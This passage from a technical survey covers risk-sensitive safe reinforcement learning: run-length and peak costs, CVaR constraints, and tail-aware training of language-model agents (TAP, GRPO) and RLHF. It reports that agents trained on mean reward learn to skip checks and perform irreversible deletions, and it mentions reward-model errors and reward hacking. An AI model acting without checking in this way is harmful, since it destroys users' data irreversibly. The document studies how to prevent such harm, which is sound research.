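The simplest change is to assign a cost of $k$ to the $k$-th consecutive unsafe step. A run of $L$ unsafe steps then has a total cost of $1+2+\dots+L=L(L+1)/2$. Under a budget of 25, an episode can contain 25 isolated unsafe steps or a run of six (cost 21), but not a run of seven (cost 28).

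This cost also makes a limit on the mean sensitive to some rare disasters. Take the earlier policy that enters a trap in 1% of episodes and spends 200 unsafe steps there. Its ordinary cost has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 20 at $\alpha=0.1$, both within a budget of 25. If the 200 steps are consecutive, each such episode now has a cost of 20,100, which raises the mean to 201, above the budget. If the steps are isolated, the mean stays at 2, and the designer still needs a tail criterion to limit them more tightly.

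The state must include a counter for the length of the current run, just as it must include the running total when the cost depends on that total. Existing algorithms such as SAC-Lagrangian then apply without further changes.

Other patterns of harm require more memory to detect. Prashant and Easwaran point out that labelling individual states as safe or unsafe misses harm that arises from a sequence of states, such as when a vehicle's average speed over some period exceeds a limit. To compute a moving average exactly, the state has to contain every speed in the window, because the oldest speed drops out at each step.

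When nobody can write down the harmful pattern, an algorithm can try to learn it from examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a model on episodes labelled safe or unsafe. The model maintains a vector that summarises the episode so far, and the policy receives this vector because it could not fully comply with the constraint using the current state alone. The method depends on its labels, and the model may classify a dangerous pattern as safe if the examples don't include it.

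A counter that resets after one safe step creates a loophole. If the robot leaves the hazard for a single step after 13 unsafe ones and then returns for 12 more, the cost falls from 325 to 169, although a hot motor would hardly have cooled. A quantity that fades gradually represents heat better:

$$z_{t+1}=\rho z_t+c_t,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, one safe step reduces $z$ by only a tenth. The designer can penalize $z$ or limit it directly, but has to choose $\rho$ to match how quickly the system recovers.

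Run-length costs also make the tail harder to estimate. An episode that is unsafe throughout now costs 500,500 instead of 1,000. Confidence bounds that depend on the maximum cost become correspondingly looser, and a safety critic has to learn values over a much wider range. Capping the counter would help, but every unsafe step past the cap would then add the same cost, however long the run. With or without a cap, the cost does not reflect the severity of a single step, so a brief but violent impact still costs 1 unless the designer also weights it by force.

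### Limits at every step

Under a total-cost constraint, low costs at some steps can offset high costs at others. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring the mean cost of each decision to stay below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and two decisions have mean costs of 0.2 and 0.8, the second violates the constraint by 0.3, even though their average is 0.5.

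A harmless action can lead to a state where every option is harmful, so checking only the current cost isn't enough. For example, a robot moving towards a wall too fast to stop has not yet incurred any cost. Zuo and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of the episode. They call an action safe if its mean cost is within the threshold and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. This definition rules out continuing towards the wall without braking at the last point where the robot could still stop.

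Their algorithm has to learn which actions are safe, so it permits violations during training. For a finite set of states and actions, they prove that the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The state does not have to include past costs, although the set of safe actions can depend on the time step.

If costs are 0 or 1 and certain once the robot has chosen an action, any per-step threshold below 1 forbids every unsafe step. Both robots then fail, including the one whose brief violations might have been acceptable. If costs are uncertain, small risks can accumulate. An action with a 1% chance of collision meets a threshold of 0.01 each time, but a robot that takes 1,000 such actions will almost certainly collide at least once.

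Some stepwise limits are weaker still. One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the mean cost at each time step, averaged over all the states the policy might be in. If every 1,000-step episode contains 25 consecutive unsafe steps starting at a random time, any given step is unsafe in only about 2.5% of episodes. The policy would satisfy a limit of 0.03 at every step even though every episode contains a long violation.

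A stepwise limit on the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, is equivalent to a limit on total cost, so neither depends on the order in which costs occur. To forbid long runs of harm but allow short ones, the designer can instead limit the number $k$ of consecutive harmful steps, for example by requiring $k\le 5$ at every step. The state must then include $k$.

### Peak costs and reachability

For impacts, the highest cost in an episode may matter more than the total. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) limits attention to this peak and minimises its CVaR. The paper notes that a recursion on the ordinary state doesn't work in general, and adds the highest cost so far:

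$$z_{t+1}=\max(z_t,c_t).$$

The agent needs to know the largest impact so far because an impact of 300 newtons raises the peak if the previous largest was 200, but not if it was 400. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) also adds this value for systems that run without a fixed end.

A peak criterion is weak because it does not measure repeated harm. In the same example, after one impact of 400 newtons, any number of further impacts up to that level leaves the peak unchanged. The peak also does not measure duration, so with costs of 0 or 1 it is 1 for both robots. Using the run counter as the cost at each step makes the peak equal to the longest run, which is 1 for one robot and 25 for the other. A policy could still have many runs of 25 in one episode without increasing the peak.

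Reachability critics estimate the highest cost still to come instead of the sum. In a deterministic environment, the highest future cost under the safest possible behaviour satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\max\Big(c(s,a),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

A value of 0 means that the robot can avoid harm for the rest of the episode, and a value of 1 means that it can't. Unlike discounted cost, this value doesn't shrink when harm is further in the future, so unavoidable harm 500 steps ahead counts in full. The critic needs no record of past costs because its value depends only on what can still happen. However, the update without discounting doesn't steadily reduce the critic's errors, and methods that restore a discount to stabilize learning also give distant harm less weight.

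Reachability suits harm that should never happen. Once the robot is inside a hazard, every action has a value of 1, so the critic's values don't favor leaving sooner. Such a critic is also hard to learn accurately. Feasibility gating, which predicts whether a violation lies ahead, was one of the approaches that failed to control the tail in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests.

### Tail limits on duration

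CVaR can be applied to any number that summarises an episode. Suppose all episodes have 25 unsafe steps, isolated in 95% of them and consecutive in the other 5%. Total cost is always 25. The longest run has a mean of 2.2, but its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is

$$\frac{0.05\times 25+0.05\times 1}{0.1}=13.$$

If the designer limits runs to an average of ten steps in the worst tenth of episodes, this policy violates that CVaR limit, but it would satisfy the same limit on the mean over all episodes.

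The state must then include enough history to track both the pattern and the tail criterion. For CVaR of the longest run, it must include the lengths of the current run and the longest run so far. For CVaR of a run-length cost, it must include the length of the current run and the remaining threshold. These additions enlarge the state space the critic has to learn, and its training data may contain few long runs late in an episode.

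Eckel and colleagues' CVaR version of EMCC measures the tail of the longest run during training, but no algorithm in their study optimised it. They propose a training objective based on EMCC as future work. Until such methods exist, a designer can at least record the longest run, the peak and the total for every test episode and compute the CVaR of each without changing the policy or the simulator.

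## Rare harm in the training of language-model agents

Language models now work as agents that run code, edit files and change databases, and some of their mistakes are irreversible. In one simulated task, an agent must retire three old pricing tables after a company has moved to a new system. The agent can delete all three in a single call. But in 10% of episodes, a nightly job still uses the tables, and they hold the only copy of 1,126 prices that managers entered after the move. The agent can discover this only by checking first, which reduces its reward.

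In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SafeTask, a collection of 1,295 tasks in which a hidden state makes immediate action harmless in most episodes and harmful in a few. The harmful state, called the risky world, occurs in 12.4% of episodes on average. The user's request is always innocent, so refusing it would not help. Dong, Shi and colleagues found that training on mean reward teaches agents to stop checking before they act, and they propose tail-aware post-training (TAP) as a remedy.

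### Why checking fades

In their worked example, harm reduces the reward by 1.5 and occurs in 10% of the episodes where the agent acts at once. Checking first prevents the harm but always reduces the reward by 0.3. If acting at once without harm gives a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.85 for acting at once and 0.7 for checking first. Maximising the mean therefore selects the risky policy, as it did with the robot's shortcut through a hazard.

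Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, runs the same request several times and compares the results. Each run receives an advantage, $z_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Training then makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of ten runs, the example might give:

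| What the agent did | Runs | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted at once, no harm | 8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Checked first | 1 | 0.7 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Acted at once, harm | 1 | −0.5 | −2.94 | −8.85 |

GRPO penalises the harmful run heavily, but the agent cannot see the hidden state, so it behaved the same way in the eight harmless direct runs. The advantages of all nine direct runs add up to 0.27, and the run with a check has an advantage of −0.27. Training therefore makes acting without a check more common, and later groups contain fewer checks to learn from.

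Raising the penalty for harm is less effective under GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under a plain mean, checking would score better once the penalty exceeded 3, because a tenth of that exceeds 0.3. But under GRPO, a single harmful run in a group of $G$ runs cannot have an advantage below $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the penalty. In groups without harm, the penalty has no effect and the runs with checks still score lowest. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the penalties by eight, the agents still caused harm in 94–96% of risky-world episodes on SafeTask. They did not test subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty might still work in that case.

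### TAP's objective

TAP replaces the mean with the entropic risk,

$$\mathcal R_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta r}\big],\qquad \beta<0.$$

This is the guaranteed reward that a risk-averse user with an exponential utility function would value as highly as the uncertain reward. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ goes to zero and the worst outcome as $\beta$ becomes very negative. At $\beta=-2$, acting at once is worth about 0.47 in the example, so checking is better, at 0.7.

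CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ would also favour checking, since the worst tenth of direct runs earns −0.5. But CVaR weights all outcomes in the worst fraction $\alpha$ equally and ignores the rest, while entropic risk counts every outcome and gives exponentially more weight to lower rewards. TAP has no budget, so it discourages harm without limiting it to a stated level.

The algorithm changes only how GRPO computes advantages:

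$$w_i=\frac{e^{\beta z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta z_j}},\qquad A_i=1-G\,w_i.$$

In the group of ten, the harmful run receives nearly all the weight. The advantages of the nine direct runs now add up to −0.95, and the run with a check has an advantage of 0.95, so training favours checking.

TAP uses the standardised rewards $z_i$ because the rewards within a group become more alike as training proceeds. With raw rewards and a fixed $\beta$, the extra weight on bad runs would shrink, and the method would move closer to optimising the mean reward. Without standardisation, Gemma-3-4B caused harm in 99.6% of risky-world episodes on SafeTask, compared with 56.9% under the full method.

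Standardisation also has drawbacks. Like GRPO, TAP is insensitive to very large penalties, so it may treat a disaster much like a moderate accident. It can also penalise caution. If nine of ten runs act immediately without harm and one checks first, the run that checks gets the lowest reward and an advantage of −8.9, compared with −3 in GRPO. Dong and colleagues use groups of 32. When the risk is 10%, only about 3% of these groups contain no risky-world episode, but at a risk of 1%, 72% would contain none.

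Trainers can sample the risky world more often and then correct for the oversampling. On two other benchmarks, Dong and colleagues sampled it in 40% of training episodes and reweighted the runs to match a rate of 10%. This method works only for hazards the designer already knows how to simulate.

The right degree of caution also depends on the user. In a toy problem based on US financial returns from 1927 to 2025, TAP almost always chose one-month Treasury bills over shares, and the expected annual return fell from 12.2% to 3.3%. Someone investing for decades might reasonably prefer the shares.

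### Safety and task success

Dong and colleagues trained three open models on SafeTask and on CAPE-Bench, which contains pairs of tasks that differ only in a hidden fact, such as who owns a file. They also tested Lagrangian GRPO, which adds a limit on the harm rate and an adaptive weight similar to the safety weight $\kappa$.

| Benchmark and model | Untrained | GRPO | Lagrangian GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
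| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

*Percentage of risky-world episodes in which the agent caused harm.*

GRPO made every agent less safe than it was before training, while TAP made every agent safer. TAP's task completion in the safe world was at most about five percentage points below GRPO's, except for OLMo on CAPE-Bench, where TAP reached 74.6% and GRPO 84.6%. On shop tasks from a third benchmark, τ-bench, where a customer may withdraw a request at the last moment, TAP cut Qwen's harm from 51.2% to 3.1% and raised completion from 16.3% to 20.0%.

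Prompting untrained models to check before changing or deleting data was less effective overall. It slightly raised harm on CAPE-Bench, but on SafeTask it reduced OLMo's harm to 80.0%, just below TAP's 81.6%.

The failure of Lagrangian GRPO is weak evidence against constraints, because a strict enough limit on the harm rate would force the agent to check. The more likely cause is that training lasted only 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench, which gave the adaptive weight little time to grow.

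The design of the tasks also partly explains GRPO's losses. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if acting immediately earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe path. For Qwen and Gemma, every request also included an instruction to use "as few tool calls as possible". The experiments show what happens when the option that earns more on average has worse tail outcomes, but not how often this occurs in ordinary training.

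Qwen's perfect score on CAPE-Bench covers only four task templates, all of which also appeared in training. Dong and colleagues kept only templates on which the untrained model sometimes checked. Each result comes from a single training run, except for TAP with Qwen on SafeTask, which had three.

TAP mostly preserved general skills, with the worrying exception that Gemma became worse at recognising when none of its tools suited a request. Its accuracy fell from 51% to 38% on one test set and from 57% to 42% on another, while GRPO improved accuracy on both.

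### Repeated runs

An agent that causes harm with probability $p$ in each independent run causes it at least once in $k$ runs with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each run independently has probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in $n$ runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p=1\%$, this chance is 15% for 16 runs and 63% for 100. To keep it below 5% over 1,000 runs, $p$ must be at most about one in 20,000.

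The untrained Qwen model caused harm in 31.2% of risky-world episodes on CAPE-Bench. If 10% of episodes are risky, $p$ is 3.1% and the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one harm in 16 runs. Dong and colleagues measured 38.0%. For Qwen after TAP on SafeTask, the formula gives 75%, but they found that the agent harmed the user at least once on 59.8% of tasks. The formula's estimate is too high because it applies one average $p$ to every task. An agent that checks reliably on some tasks and rarely on others concentrates its failures on the same tasks, and several failures on one task count only once.

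The benchmarks draw a new hidden state for each run, but a real company's database may have the same hidden dependency every day. Suppose one company in ten has such a dependency, and the agent never checks for it. The agent would harm 10% of companies, however often it ran. If each run instead drew a new state with a 10% chance of a dependency, the agent would harm 81% of companies within 16 runs.

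### Prompts, answers and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. A CVaR objective here can refer to several different tails. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every prompt, while model B always gives one on 10% of prompts and never on the others. If a harmful answer costs 1, their CVaRs at $\alpha=0.1$ are:

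| What the tail contains | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth of all answers, pooled over prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Worst tenth of answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 1 | 0.1 |
| Worst tenth of prompts, ranked by mean harm | 0.1 | 1 |

Early work used the pooled tail. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on whole batches at first, then gradually dropped all but the lowest-scoring episodes. When the model had to continue the most negative film reviews in a positive tone, its average score was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with this method, though the standard deviations across three training runs were 0.37 and 0.51. The gains on two toxicity tasks were smaller but more consistent. These scores are averages over the hardest prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst answers were.

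Pooling all the data under one CVaR threshold can select the wrong examples. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) trains models to respond consistently however the same text is split into tokens. In that setting, a pooled threshold selects whole prompts instead of the worst tokenizations of each prompt.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the tail over the answers to each prompt. A small network predicts a separate threshold for each prompt and $\alpha$, and the language model receives $\alpha$ as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining. They trained a 70-million-parameter model at five values of $\alpha$ and tested it at four values in between, with five random seeds.

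On a harmlessness test where higher is better, the worst fifth of answers averaged 8.54. For separate models trained with the earlier method, the average was 8.48 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 5.57 with $\alpha=0.9$. The $\alpha=0.1$ model also scored higher than the $\alpha=0.9$ model on the worst 80% of answers, 9.14 to 8.74. This is surprising because the $\alpha=0.9$ model was trained to maximise a similar measure, so poor optimisation may explain part of the gap.

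CVaR may help less here than in TAP's setting, for a theoretical reason. If the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, always giving the highest-scoring answer maximises both the mean and CVaR. The two objectives differ in practice partly because RLHF also penalises departures from the original model, which keeps answers varied. When a hazard is hidden, the same action can have different outcomes, so the policy with the best mean and the policy with the best CVaR can differ even without that penalty.

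The tail of the distribution over prompts matters when new training damages existing safety behaviour. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) add a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning. The constraint is intended to limit to 5% the share of safety examples on which the model becomes noticeably less likely to give the safe response. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on a sentiment task with half the data replaced by harmful examples. With the constraint, the model gave harmful responses to 34% of test prompts, compared with 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35% before fine-tuning. On a mathematics task, the constraint also kept harm near its original level, but accuracy was 27% instead of 63%.

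*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses the related risk that users' prompts will differ from those in training.

A third kind of tail comes from errors in the reward model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for the same answer varied widely. In a toy problem with three possible answers, optimising noisy scores made the policy worse than its starting point in 39% of trials. Accounting for each score's uncertainty reduced this to 0.15%.

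Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply entropic risk to the scores that several reward models give the same answer. The result ranges from the average score to the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average approximates the values in between. They suggest CVaR when the scores have heavy tails. None of these rules helps if all the reward models make the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their error.

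Using CVaR to protect against rare harm can make training more vulnerable to errors in the reward model. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* points out that if the reward model misjudges the worst outcomes, CVaR can multiply the effect of that error by up to $1/\alpha$.
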